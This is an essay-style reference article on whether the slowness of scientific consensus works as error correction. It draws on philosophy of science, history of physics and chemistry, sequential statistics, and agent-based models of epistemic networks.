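# Is the slowness of scientific consensus a form of error correction?

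## The claim and how scientific opinion changes

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the researchers in a field that a claim is settled enough to build on. It forms without a vote, and often slowly. Decades can pass between the paper that proposes a theory and the textbook that teaches it as fact. There is disagreement about whether this slowness protects science, because false theories take time to refute, or mostly delays the acceptance of true ones.

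The August 2026 essay *When Errors Become Consensus* gives one of the plainest statements of the view that slow consensus protects science from error. Its author, Jason Hu, is Director of Research Integrity Engagement at the publisher Taylor & Francis. Hu writes that errors used to spread slowly through the literature because review articles took time to compile and textbooks changed gradually, and that this inertia "acted as a form of containment". Hu thinks the containment has since failed, and that repetition across papers, databases and AI systems can now produce a "synthetic consensus" with no independent tests behind it.

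Hu spends only a few sentences of the essay on the claim about the past and does not count the errors that slow textbooks kept out. The claim also has an obvious problem, since a textbook that takes ten years to adopt a new error presumably takes about as long to drop an old one. Hu's own leading example, Justus von Liebig's nineteenth-century theory of protein, is an error that persisted. True ideas can also take a long time to gain acceptance. When a reader brought up Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, Hu called it the "mirror case", correct and in print but practically invisible for thirty-five years.

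The historian of science Naomi Oreskes also defends slowness, but her concern is haste before publication. "Good science takes time," she wrote in *The Dangers of Fast Science*, published in Scientific American in 2024. Researchers now publish more than seven million papers a year, up from fewer than a million in 1980, and one study found 265 authors who averaged a paper every five days. The Nobel laureate Frances Arnold retracted a paper after her laboratory failed to replicate it, and admitted she had been "a bit busy" when it was submitted.

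All this supports more care before submission, but Oreskes's historical examples don't show that slow consensus corrects errors. Heliocentrism took more than fifty years to gain broad acceptance and continental drift took about half a century, while nearly a century separated Friedrich Miescher's identification of DNA from the discovery of the double helix. These ideas were all correct, and most of that time may have been wasted. The DNA case is hardly about acceptance at all, since for most of that century nobody had proposed the double helix.

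### Planck's complaint

Max Planck, the physicist who began quantum theory, had himself waited for other scientists to accept his ideas. In *A Scientific Autobiography*, published in English in 1950, he wrote that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents" but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Sociologists of science call this Planck's principle.

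Planck's original German is milder than the English translation. Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth* prints both versions. Planck's verb *pflegt* shows that he was describing what *usually* happens, but the English leaves this out. The popular version, that science advances one funeral at a time, is not Planck's wording either. Garson O'Toole (2017), in *Adage*, traced "funeral by funeral" to the economist Paul Samuelson, who used it in 1975 and credited Planck with the idea.

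The remark grew out of a quarrel about heat, not quantum theory. Planck held that heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one differs fundamentally from a weight sinking to the ground, because nothing can completely reverse the flow of heat. The energeticists, a school around the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, treated the two processes as perfectly analogous and saw no need for irreversibility. Planck recalled that his proofs "fell on deaf ears" against the authority of Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach.

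What happened next fits the principle rather badly. By Planck's own account, his thesis won because Ludwig Boltzmann derived the one-way behaviour of heat from the motion of atoms, and he called his own contribution to the struggle "entirely superfluous". He names no energeticist whose death decided the dispute. Planck had also been somewhat hostile to the atomic theory, because he thought the growth of entropy (the quantity that measures irreversibility) was a law without exceptions, while Boltzmann thought it was a law of probability. But by 1900 Planck was building his own theory of radiation on Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability, so he was himself an opponent who changed his mind. One anecdote cannot settle whether deaths change a field, but this one supports the principle less strongly than its fame suggests.

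### From first paper to textbook

A claim usually begins as a paper that a journal sends to a few specialists for review. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (Blekhman) lists earlier delays from ethics approvals, biosafety approvals and legal agreements over data and materials, which all take many months. Finding willing reviewers now takes months too, and revisions can take years. These delays are forms of institutional inertia, the resistance to change that comes from peer review, funding, training, textbooks and careers. Some of this inertia involves judging the claim, but some, such as a lawyer's delay over a data agreement, has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. The judging also looks unreliable. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists failure to detect major errors and resistance to heterodox findings among the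 known faults of human review, so reviewers can accept wrong claims or reject correct ones.

Once the paper is out, other researchers may try to replicate it by testing its claim again with new data. Replication lag is the time between a claim's publication and its first serious independent test. It can be very short when someone already has the data. Planck presented a new formula for heat radiation to the Berlin Physical Society on 19 October 1900. His colleague Heinrich Rubens compared it that same night with measurements he had already made, and told Planck the next morning that they agreed. The lag can run to decades when nobody has the data, the instrument or the interest.

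A repeated test must also be independent to be worth much. Thomas Kuhn, in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), describes how Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier each examined the gas later called oxygen. Both used the standard test for the "goodness" of air, mixing the gas with a fixed proportion of nitric oxide and measuring what remained. Both got roughly the result for ordinary air and identified the gas as air. Priestley tried other proportions only much later, partly by accident, and found that almost nothing remained. The two chemists had agreed because they used the same procedure, which could not distinguish the gas from ordinary air.

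Review articles then summarise the work, and textbooks pass it on to students. But a claim can skip a stage when authors cite and summarise a result that nobody has retested, and the summary makes the result look firmer than it is. By the time students learn a theory from a textbook, institutional inertia favours it over any possible replacement.

Generational turnover, in which younger researchers replace older ones who retire or die, plays a role mostly at this late stage, when the remaining opponents of a new theory hold the professorships and train the students. Planck's career is an unusually neat example. Gustav Kirchhoff had expressly disapproved of Planck's doctoral dissertation on entropy, and in 1889, after Kirchhoff's death, Planck took over his position in Berlin.

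Kuhn calls what the students absorb a "paradigm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two senses of the word. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a model solution that others imitate, such as Lavoisier's use of the chemical balance. In the wide sense, it is the whole set of theories, values, instruments and techniques that a research community shares. On this account, a consensus forms when one school solves the problems that all the schools face, impressively enough to win over the others' followers. In the "normal science" that follows, researchers solve puzzles within the paradigm and ignore or explain away results that do not fit it (anomalies). If enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and look for a replacement.

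Kuhn wrote that "even resistance to change has a use." He reasoned that a community that does not give up its paradigm too easily will not chase every oddity, and that only people who know precisely what to expect can notice that something has gone wrong. This is a serious argument for some delay, and it explains how a conservative field comes to find deep problems in its own theory. However, it does not show that the field resists wrong replacements more than right ones.

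The experiment Kuhn uses to illustrate resistance leaves the same gap. The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of them doctored, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people confidently identified the doctored cards as ordinary ones. Most caught on as the exposures grew longer, but more than a tenth of the doctored cards went unidentified even at forty times the average exposure people needed to identify ordinary cards. Expectation delayed true reports of strange cards, but nobody was given a false report of one, so the experiment can't show whether the same expectation would have protected anyone from believing it.

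### When a delay corrects errors

A claim may be true or false, and a field may accept it or not. That gives four outcomes.

| | The field accepts the claim | The field dismisses or neglects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **The claim is false** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

A field makes a false acceptance when it adopts a wrong claim, and a false rejection when it dismisses or neglects a right one. Neglect counts because Mendel's work went unrecognized for thirty-five years without anyone refuting it. Continental drift was a false rejection in 1930 and a correct acceptance by 1980, so each outcome needs a date. "True" here means something like "borne out by the best later evidence", since we have no better way to judge. Kuhn would have objected even to that; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to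 deny that any sense can be made of a theory's nearness to the truth. But without some such notion, we can't ask whether slow consensus corrects errors.

A delay corrects errors only if it is selective, holding back false claims more than true ones. Suppose a field has 100 new claims, 40 true and 60 false. If it acts fast, it accepts 30 true claims and 30 false ones within ten years, so half of what it builds on is wrong. A delay that halves both numbers leaves it with 15 true claims and 15 false ones, so half are still wrong. A selective delay might instead let through 24 true claims and 6 false ones, so that only a fifth are wrong.

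A defender of slowness could reply that 15 false acceptances are better than 30, and where a false acceptance harms patients, this may be reason enough to wait. But that is caution rather than error correction, because the field has fewer errors only by accepting fewer claims. Rejecting half of all claims at random would have the same effect. A list of errors that never reached the textbooks therefore proves little on its own, without knowing how many true claims the same delay kept out.

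Whether slowness corrects errors also depends largely on what happens during the delay. "Slow" can mean time spent testing, time spent keeping rival theories alive, or time in which nothing relevant happens, and *A Scientific Autobiography* gives an example of each. Rubens tested Planck's formula overnight. Two other experimenters, Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim, believed they had found deviations from it, but traced them to an error in calculation and withdrew their objections. This kind of work would have exposed the formula if it had been wrong.

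In the years after 1900, Planck kept pursuing an alternative to a break with classical physics by trying to fit his new constant, the quantum of action, into the classical theory. Some colleagues saw this as close to a tragedy. Planck disagreed, because the failures convinced him that atomic problems needed wholly new methods. A delay like this can help scientists choose between rival theories, provided that somebody is working on the alternatives.

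Sometimes the delay is time in which nothing happens. When Planck finished his dissertation in 1879, he found no interest even among the physicists closest to the topic. Hermann von Helmholtz probably never read it. Rudolf Clausius, whose work it extended, did not answer Planck's letters and was not at home when he called. Kirchhoff disapproved of it, but he did give a reason. Physicists would have ignored a false dissertation just as easily as a sound one, so it is hard to see how years of neglect could favour the truth.

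Most real delays mix the three, and the number of years alone does not show the proportions. The number itself may also be uncertain. Bryan Kam, in Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020), quotes Kuhn's statement that Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death. Copernicus died in 1543, the year his book appeared, so Kuhn and Oreskes count from the same year, but Oreskes's figure for broad acceptance is only "more than 50 years". Kam also quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who said quantum theory took eleven years to reach final acceptance, and Kam wonders whether such shifts are getting faster. A handful of famous cases cannot show that they are, especially when different people dated them using different ideas of acceptance.

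The question has become pressing because AI systems now produce and test results in days or less. *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* (Barnett and Spick, 2026) reports that an AI agent can produce a plausible new paper in 30 minutes. King and Worthington found AI reviews of papers better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous post whose author had two AI agents redo analyses by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman and a third check the results. The post's author released neither data nor code, so nobody else could check the work.

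## Arguments about when waiting removes errors

Simple arithmetic shows how much testing during a delay can achieve. Suppose a field has 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Its tests pass 80% of true hypotheses (their power) and 5% of false ones (their false-positive rate). After one round, 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones have passed, so only 64% of the positive results are true, even though the tests are fairly good.

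Now suppose the field waits ten years before it accepts any of these 125 claims. It could spend the time in several ways.

| What researchers do during the ten years | True claims left | False claims left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Run a second, independent test | 64 | about 2 | 97% |
| Run a second test with a shared flaw, so that half the false claims pass again | 64 | about 22 | 74% |
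| Run a second, independent test, then a third on the claims that failed it | about 77 | about 4 | 95% |

The independent second test removes nearly all the false claims, but the field has lost 36 of its 100 true hypotheses, 20 in the first round and 16 in the second. A third test on the 59 claims that failed the second would recover about 13 true hypotheses and accept only two more false ones.

The ten years do not affect the result. Running the second test the next morning would give the same 97%, and waiting a century without a second test would leave the figure at 64%. The increase depends on how much more often true claims pass the second test than false ones do. True claims pass sixteen times as often when the test is independent (80% against 5%), but only 1.6 times as often when it has the shared flaw.

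John Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005) gives the general rule that the chance a positive finding is true depends on how likely it was beforehand, the power of the study and the significance level. Better tests of the same kind can't remove every error, because bias limits the share of findings that are true even when there are no chance errors. Ioannidis (2007), replying to two critics, gave a formula for this limit. If bias turns a tenth of the results that should have been negative into reported findings, perfect tests would still leave only 53% of the findings true in the example above.

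More testing can make findings less reliable if researchers publish only their successes. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that a little replication greatly improves the odds that a finding is true, but they also cited Ioannidis's result that individual findings become less trustworthy as more teams study a subject. Suppose ten teams test each of the 1,000 hypotheses and the field counts any single success as a discovery. A false hypothesis has a 40% chance of at least one success, so about 361 false claims join the 100 true ones and the share of true claims falls to 22%. Waiting for all ten teams would leave the field worse off than stopping after the first, unless it also counted the failures.

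### How high to set the bar

If testing is what removes errors, a field still has to decide how much testing to require. The statistician Abraham Wald solved a simpler version of this problem while working on quality control in manufacturing. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) replaced the fixed sample size with a procedure in which the investigator checks the evidence after every observation and stops as soon as it is strong enough to accept or reject the hypothesis.

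An investigator tosses a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Each head is 1.2 times as likely if the coin is biased (0.6 against 0.5), and each tail is 0.8 times as likely (0.4 against 0.5). The investigator starts at 1 and multiplies by 1.2 after each head and 0.8 after each tail. This product, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the tosses so far favour bias. The investigator declares the coin biased if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, declares it fair if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise keeps tossing. Here α is the tolerable risk of calling a fair coin biased, and β is the tolerable risk of calling a biased coin fair. If both risks are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

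Stricter limits require more tosses, on average about 130 for risks of 5%, 220 for risks of 1%, and 340 for risks of 0.1%. At the 5% level, a test with its length fixed in advance would need roughly twice as many tosses as Wald's. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer observations on average. So even the most efficient test has to collect evidence, but it stops once the evidence meets its limits. The error risks are the same whether the coin is tossed once a second or once a year.

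Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, let the investigator decide which risks were acceptable, and so how strict the limits should be. That seems right for science too. Wrongly accepting a drug may kill people, while wrongly accepting a minor claim about beetles may waste a year of a student's time, so it would be odd to demand the same evidence for both.

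The number of tests a claim needs also depends on its starting odds. In the example of the 1,000 hypotheses, each independent test that a claim passes multiplies the odds that it is true by 16. A claim that starts at one in ten needs two passes to reach 97%, but one that starts at one in 10,000 needs five to reach 99%. Geneticists face low starting odds when they scan the whole genome for variants linked to a disease, because nearly all the candidates are false. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* (2008) uses this kind of calculation, with the probability after one study as the starting point for the next, and addresses whether replicated associations are always true.

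This gives conservatives a good argument. A theory that contradicts a well-tested one starts with poor odds, so it should have to pass more tests than a theory that contradicts nothing. But the old theory's record should count only once, in the starting odds. If its defenders demand more evidence every time the new theory meets their standard, they are no longer following anything like Wald's procedure, and the delay is longer than their chosen level of accuracy requires. Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the investigator gives up on a claim. Most scientific fields have no agreed equivalent, and a claim can stay undecided for decades because nobody is testing it.

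The analogy has a serious weakness. Wald's method needs two exact hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every observation. Hypotheses about a coin meet this requirement, but two theories of heat generally don't, because physicists may disagree about what each theory predicts and whether the instruments can be trusted. Most philosophical arguments for waiting concern choices between theories of this second kind.

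### Polanyi's defence of his own rejection

Between 1914 and 1916 Michael Polanyi, a chemist who later became a philosopher, proposed a theory of adsorption, the sticking of gases to solid surfaces. He argued that a solid attracts gas molecules over some distance, so a layer many molecules thick can form. Irving Langmuir's rival theory held that gas molecules bind directly to the surface in a single layer. Physicists at the time thought the forces involved were electrical and could not reach through one layer of molecules to the next. Polanyi defended his theory before leading experts in Berlin, including Albert Einstein and Fritz Haber, and failed to convince them. In 1930 he and the physicist Fritz London answered the objection with an explanation of the attraction based on quantum mechanics, but the theory stayed out of favour for years.

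Polanyi told this story in the journal Science in 1963 and, surprisingly, defended the system that had rejected him. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists need a shared view of how the world works, or nonsense would swamp their journals.
2. To maintain that view, they must presume that evidence against it is mistaken, even when they can't say what is wrong with it.
3. This presumption will sometimes suppress a true theory.
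4. No milder presumption would keep out the nonsense.

If all four are correct, the decades of rejection were a price worth paying for scientific authority.

The first and third premises seem hard to deny. The second is plausible as a rule for a first reading. If 95 of every 100 unorthodox claims are wrong, a chemist who ignores them all will be right 95 times. This supports initial skepticism toward a claim, but it does little to show how long that skepticism should last. Polanyi's critics had a specific physical objection to his theory, and it was reasonable to give it weight until it was answered in 1930. It's difficult to see which errors the continued neglect of his theory prevented after that.

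The fourth premise needs evidence that Polanyi did not have, since he could not compare chemistry with a more tolerant version of the field. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared the scientific community to an economy, in which independent people coordinate without central direction. Economists can compare markets that have different rules, but a scientist cannot make a similar comparison from a single career.

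Michael Polanyi's account is also subject to survivorship bias, because scientists whose careers ended after such a failure were unlikely to be invited to defend the outcome in *Science*. His son, the chemist John Polanyi, writes in *Michael Polanyi, The Scientist* that the failure of the adsorption theory could easily have ended his father's scientific career. Michael's career survived because he found a post in Berlin and succeeded at other problems, starting with the structure of cellulose.

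John Polanyi also gives a different reason for the rejection. His father had taught himself the subject and ignored what others in it were thinking, and the result was "the price of amateurism". When Michael Polanyi worked out the theory, he had not heard of Langmuir's. On this account, the chemists roughly judged quality by whether a newcomer had dealt with the existing work. Such a test probably rejects more bad theories than good ones, but it is quick to apply, and applying it for thirty years doesn't make it more informative.

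### Some use for dogmatism

*Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, collects a debate about Kuhn's picture of science in which nearly everyone found some use for stubbornness. Even the philosopher Karl Popper, best known for the view that scientists should try to refute their theories, wrote, "I have always stressed the need for some dogmatism." He reasoned that if scientists give in to criticism too easily, they will never find out how powerful their theories are.

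Waiting can prevent scientists from wrongly rejecting a young theory. Such a theory usually conflicts with some of the evidence, and some of that evidence is wrong. Paul Feyerabend pointed to Dayton Miller's repetition of the Michelson–Morley experiment. The original experiment had found no sign of the ether through which light was supposed to travel. Miller's results disagreed, and no one satisfactorily explained the disturbances in them for about twenty-five years. Physicists would have made a bad mistake if they had dropped relativity at the first contrary result.

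Kuhn wanted more than this. In *The Essential Tension*, a talk he gave in 1959 at a Utah conference on scientific talent, he argued that a productive scientist needs a firm commitment to tradition as well as a willingness to break with it. Most participants took creativity to mean freedom from received opinion. In his reply to Popper in Lakatos and Musgrave, Kuhn accepted that revolutions are the central episodes of science, but held that scientists must live with a framework and explore it before they can break it. The two disagreed about strategy, since Popper wanted scientists to be critics at all times while Kuhn wanted them to save fundamental criticism for special occasions.

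As some evidence for his strategy, Kuhn noted that philosophers and artists constantly struggle against their traditions, much as Popper recommends, and that their fields do not progress the way physics does. This is suggestive, but I doubt it is strong evidence, since philosophy also lacks decisive experiments and agreed measurements. Popper denied that one framework normally dominates a science, pointing out that continuous and atomic theories of matter had competed fruitfully since antiquity. He also worried that the "normal" scientist accepts a new theory only when almost everybody else does. If so, conservative training might delay a false theory and then help it spread once it became fashionable.

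Imre Lakatos tried to say when scientists can reasonably be stubborn. He judged "research programmes", meaning series of theories built around a core that supporters refuse to give up, changing the surrounding assumptions when they meet contrary evidence. A programme is progressive if these changes lead to predictions of new facts, some of which experiments confirm, and degenerating if they only patch up failures afterwards. On this view, scientists can reasonably ignore a good deal of contrary evidence while their programme is progressing.

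Lakatos gave some good examples of why this takes time. The kinetic theory of heat trailed its rival for decades until 1905, when Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used it to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Albert Michelson claimed in 1881 to have refuted the theory of a stationary ether, but Hendrik Lorentz found that the theory predicted an effect only half as large as Michelson had calculated. Michelson repeated the experiment more carefully with Edward Morley in 1887, then changed his mind ten years later about which version of the ether theory it had refuted. Physicists came to see the 1887 experiment as decisive against the ether only about twenty-five years after it was performed, once Einstein had offered an alternative.

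In these cases the delay was useful because people were correcting calculations, repeating measurements and developing a competing theory. But Lakatos advised sheltering a new programme for a while from a powerful established rival, whereas institutional inertia mostly shelters the established one. His argument therefore supports research money and jobs for people working on unpopular young theories, which fits poorly with the view that slow textbooks and sceptical reviewers protect science.

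Stubbornness also protects false theories. Lakatos admitted that a programme with talented and imaginative supporters is very difficult to defeat. Whether delay favours the truth then depends on whether scientists eventually abandon degenerating programmes, and he set no deadline for doing so. Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" A programme that looks finished may be about to recover. If scientists set a deadline, they risk dropping a true theory too early, but without one his standard never obliges them to give up a programme. Wald could avoid this problem by fixing his limits before the first toss, but Lakatos had no agreed scale on which to fix them.

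### Keeping rivals alive

Feyerabend agreed that scientists should hold on to promising theories despite difficulties. He called this the principle of tenacity, and gave a reason for it besides faulty experiments. To test Copernicus's astronomy with a telescope, an observer also needs a theory of the atmosphere, a theory of motion and some understanding of how telescopes and eyes work. These need not all improve at the same pace. A true theory may therefore conflict with plain facts because the supporting sciences have not caught up.

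Feyerabend argued that if contrary facts can't remove a theory, another theory can, by making the old one's difficulties more obvious and offering the prospect of solving them. He concluded that tenacity is reasonable only alongside "proliferation", the constant invention of alternatives. His best example was Brownian motion. The accepted theory of heat treated the second law of thermodynamics as exact, and physicists couldn't use Brownian motion to refute that theory until they had the kinetic theory to interpret the motion. If the opponents of atoms had ended work on the kinetic theory in 1890, decades of careful measurement might not have exposed the error.

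Feyerabend's chapter in Lakatos and Musgrave also disputes Kuhn's history. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists used at least three incompatible approaches, based on mechanics, heat and electromagnetism. According to Feyerabend, the conflicts between them produced relativity and quantum theory. Most physicists may have kept solving small puzzles throughout, but he credited the progress to the minority who compared the approaches.

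Feyerabend's account explains better than Kuhn's how a delay might correct errors, because the alternatives supply the tests. It gives much less support to delay in general, since a field can compare three rival theories quickly or keep one orthodoxy for a century. Feyerabend also says too little about cost. A field that funded all of the endless possible alternatives would learn little about any of them. His claim that science need not suppress even the most outlandish idea is attractive as a principle of free speech, but it doesn't help a funder with money for five projects choose among them.

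Kuhn's reply brings the two closer together. Scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope but weigh them differently, so in a hard case some will back the new theory while others keep the old one. Kuhn counted this as a strength. "How else could the group as a whole hedge its bets?" he asked. In a footnote he considered calculating each theory's probability and assigning a matching share of scientists to it, but thought the idea absurd. Researchers have since used computer models to study how to divide scientists between theories, so the idea may have been less absurd than he supposed. In either version, the field benefits from disagreement, even though it slows consensus.

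### Knowing before the field does

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues instead in *Faster Than Science* (Read the Sequences) that a careful reasoner can reach the truth well before science as a whole does, and that much of the delay is waste.

Yudkowsky argues that scientists change their minds partly for bad reasons, such as prejudice or the wish for company. It takes extra evidence to cancel each unjustified shift, so a field needs more evidence than an ideal reasoner would. He also suggests that some physicists will accept an idea only when enough colleagues have, so acceptance can grow for years while the evidence stays the same. If that is right, part of the delay does not help separate true theories from false ones, because a false theory with enough early supporters would gain followers in the same way.

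The other part concerns where good hypotheses come from. Suppose a physicist is looking for the right equation among the roughly 4 billion that can be written in 32 bits. Raising one equation's probability from one in 4 billion to 10% takes about 29 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Going from 10% to 90% takes only about 6 more. Anyone who proposes the right equation as a serious candidate must therefore already have most of the evidence needed to reach 90%. Yudkowsky concludes that for a time, perhaps a short one, the scientist rationally knows something that science has not yet confirmed.

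His arithmetic is right, but I don't think it establishes knowledge. A scientist who gives an equation a 10% chance has done impressive work, but such equations will still be wrong nine times out of ten. A group can also find the answer without any member coming close to knowing it beforehand. Suppose the evidence narrows the 4 billion equations to 1,000, and a hundred scientists each test a different ten. One of them will find the right equation after giving it a chance of one in a thousand. Historians may later credit this scientist with seeing the truth early and forget the other ninety-nine.

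Those ninety-nine matter to the rest of the field because it can't find out who has reasoned carefully just by asking. In the same years that Michael Polanyi worked on his adsorption theory, he also tried to extend the third law of thermodynamics, which says that nothing can be cooled to absolute zero. John Polanyi describes that attempt as bold and ultimately a failure. Colleagues who had accepted Michael Polanyi's ideas because he was confident would have accepted a false theory along with a true one.

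Yudkowsky's leading example has a similar problem. He holds that physicists should long ago have preferred the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, to the view that only one does. No experiment has settled the question, so the example shows at most that some careful reasoners are sure they reached the right answer first, not that they did. His argument is more convincing about what should happen once good evidence is public. If academics in secure positions keep demanding more evidence, as he says one side did in the debate over evolutionary psychology, the delay is a failure to use the results of tests that researchers have already run.

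### Does survival show that slowness is useful?

Many people who defend slow science rely partly on the simpler argument that science has worked this way for centuries with great success, so the slowness must be useful. Kuhn gave a careful version of this argument in Lakatos and Musgrave. He argued that scientists behave in certain ways, that this behaviour serves essential functions, and that "in the absence of an alternate mode" that would serve similar functions, they should go on behaving essentially as they do.

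A feature's survival is good evidence that it is useful when there are many competitors and those without the feature tend to disappear. Stephen Toulmin, in the same volume, described scientific theories in roughly this way, with many variants in each generation and few survivors. This description does not fit scientific institutions as well, because for much of the modern period there has been something close to one international scientific community, and no faster community has competed with it and lost.

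Even if there had been competition, it might have rewarded universities and journals for attracting students, money and prestige rather than for accepting true theories. These institutions can survive for centuries while neglecting true theories, because almost nobody notices a discovery that a field failed to accept. A useless delay can also persist because it accompanies something useful. For example, expert criticism may well improve a paper even if the six months it spent waiting for a reviewer did not.

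Feyerabend added that a practice can lead to a good result without being a good way to reach it. Kuhn valued normal science partly because it eventually brings about its own overthrow. Feyerabend noted that scientists might also abandon a framework out of frustration, and that killing its defenders would end it too, but nobody would recommend killing them on the grounds that science had survived it.

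It isn't even clear which behaviour produced the success. The historian L. Pearce Williams complained that neither Kuhn nor Popper had enough evidence about what scientists actually do. Michael Faraday's diary and letters show that he had been testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force since 1821, but his published papers on electricity from the 1830s look like patient puzzle-solving, with each step following from the last. Someone who judged by the papers alone would credit his discoveries to the conservative habits that Kuhn describes, and might be wrong.

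Science has survived despite long being slow, which shows that slowness is not fatal and is a reason to find out what people do during a delay before eliminating it. Kuhn's conclusion goes further, but it holds only as long as researchers can't get the same benefits another way. If they could run the same independent tests and give rival theories the same chance in a tenth of the time, his argument would give them no reason to wait longer.

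## Computer models of scientific communities

Researchers can run a simulated scientific community thousands of times and change one feature of it at a time. They can't rerun the history of chemistry with more tolerant referees to test Michael Polanyi's defence of strict ones. In these simulations, called agent-based models, each scientist (an agent) follows a few simple rules, and the modeller counts how often the group settles on the right answer and how long it takes.

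### Two drugs and a ring of doctors

The most influential of these models comes from a problem about gambling. A gambler faces two slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that pay out at different rates, and can learn the rates only by playing. Trying the machine that looks worse may waste money, but a gambler who gives up on it will never find out if it was the better one. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied this two-armed bandit problem to scientific research. He later illustrated it with the decades in which doctors neglected the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers.

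Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors who choose between two drugs:

1. Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. The new drug works slightly more often or slightly less often, and nobody knows which.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better.
3. In each round, doctors with a belief above 0.5 give the new drug to a batch of patients, and the others give the old one.
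4. Each doctor sees their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, but nobody else's.
5. Each doctor then updates by Bayes' rule. The odds that the new drug is better go up or down according to how much likelier the results would be if it were better than if it were worse.
6. The rounds continue until everyone has gone back to the old drug or everyone is nearly certain that the new one is better.

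The doctors learn nothing from the old drug's results, because they already know its success rate. They get evidence about the new drug only while somebody is still using it.

Suppose the new drug works for either 60% or 40% of patients, and the true figure is 60%. Ada and Ben both start with a belief of 0.6 that the new drug is better, so each tries it on ten patients. Ada is unlucky and sees three successes, while Ben sees six. If they share their results, they have nine successes in 20 patients, and both beliefs fall to 0.4. Both return to the old drug, and if nobody else was using the new one, the group never learns that it was better. If they don't share, Ada's belief falls to 0.23 and she gives up, but Ben's rises to 0.77 and he carries on. His later results may persuade a colleague who knows them both, and that colleague may then persuade Ada.

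Zollman ran this model with groups of three to ten agents, connected in a ring, a wheel or a complete network. In the ring, each agent saw only two neighbours' results. In the wheel, one central agent shared results with all the rest. In the complete network, every agent saw all the results. He also tried every possible network of six agents. Groups with more connections agreed sooner but were more often wrong.

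His agents' problem was hard because the new method succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, and each agent ran only 1,000 trials a round. In 1,000 trials, the better method will succeed fewer than 500 times about 46% of the time. Using Wald's sequential method, an agent working alone would need roughly 330,000 trials on average to tell a success rate of 50.1% from one of 49.9% with a 5% risk of each kind of error.

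Slow communication here prevents the group from rejecting a better drug by mistake. Doctors who adopt the new drug too early keep collecting evidence about it, so if it is worse, they nearly always drop it in the end. If the group drops the drug too early, it stops testing it and gets no more evidence that could correct the mistake. The ring therefore protects a good new idea from early bad luck, but does much less to protect the group from a bad one. Defenders of slow science usually claim the opposite benefit. The model also assumes that people who use a method notice when it fails, which isn't always true.

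### Stubborn scientists

In 2010 Zollman extended the model so that no agent knew either method's success rate. Each agent's starting opinion works like a set of imaginary earlier results. An agent who starts with four imaginary successes and four failures, and then sees 470 successes in 1,000 trials, lowers their estimate from 50% to 47%. One who starts with 3,500 of each lowers it only to 49.6%, and may well keep using the method.

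When the agents drew these imaginary counts at random from between 0 and 4, the ring again did best, followed by the wheel and then the fully connected network. Raising the upper limit made the agents more stubborn. At a limit of about 3,000, the three networks, now with seven agents each, did about equally well. At 7,000 the order had reversed, and the fully connected network was by far the best. Its stubborn members did not give up on a method after one bad batch, and seeing everyone's results eventually corrected them.

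Stubborn agents in a ring did badly, mostly because many groups had still not agreed when the simulation ended after 10,000 rounds. *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models* (Šešelja 2022) points out that every network would have found the better method with enough time. But 10,000 rounds is ten million trials per agent, so for a real field, finding the better method that late would hardly differ from never finding it.

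Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a period in which its members pursue rival approaches before they settle on one. Either poor communication or stubbornness can provide this diversity, but the two together can make it last far too long.

### When the advantage disappears

Zollman reported that the ring did better than the fully connected network regardless of the gap between the two methods. Rosenstock and colleagues checked this by rerunning the 2007 model with larger gaps, larger groups and different batch sizes, at least 10,000 times for each setting. With ten agents and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank quickly as the gap grew. The middle column below, which comes from a separate calculation, gives a possible reason.

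| Success rate of the better method (the other is 50%) | Chance that a batch of 1,000 shows fewer than 500 successes | Advantage of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | Largest of the three |
| 51% | 25% | Under 2 percentage points |
| 52.5% | 5% | None detected |

Poor communication protects agents from misleading batches of results, so it helps little when such batches are rare. Smaller batches mislead more often, and the advantage of poor communication grew when the agents ran fewer trials per round.

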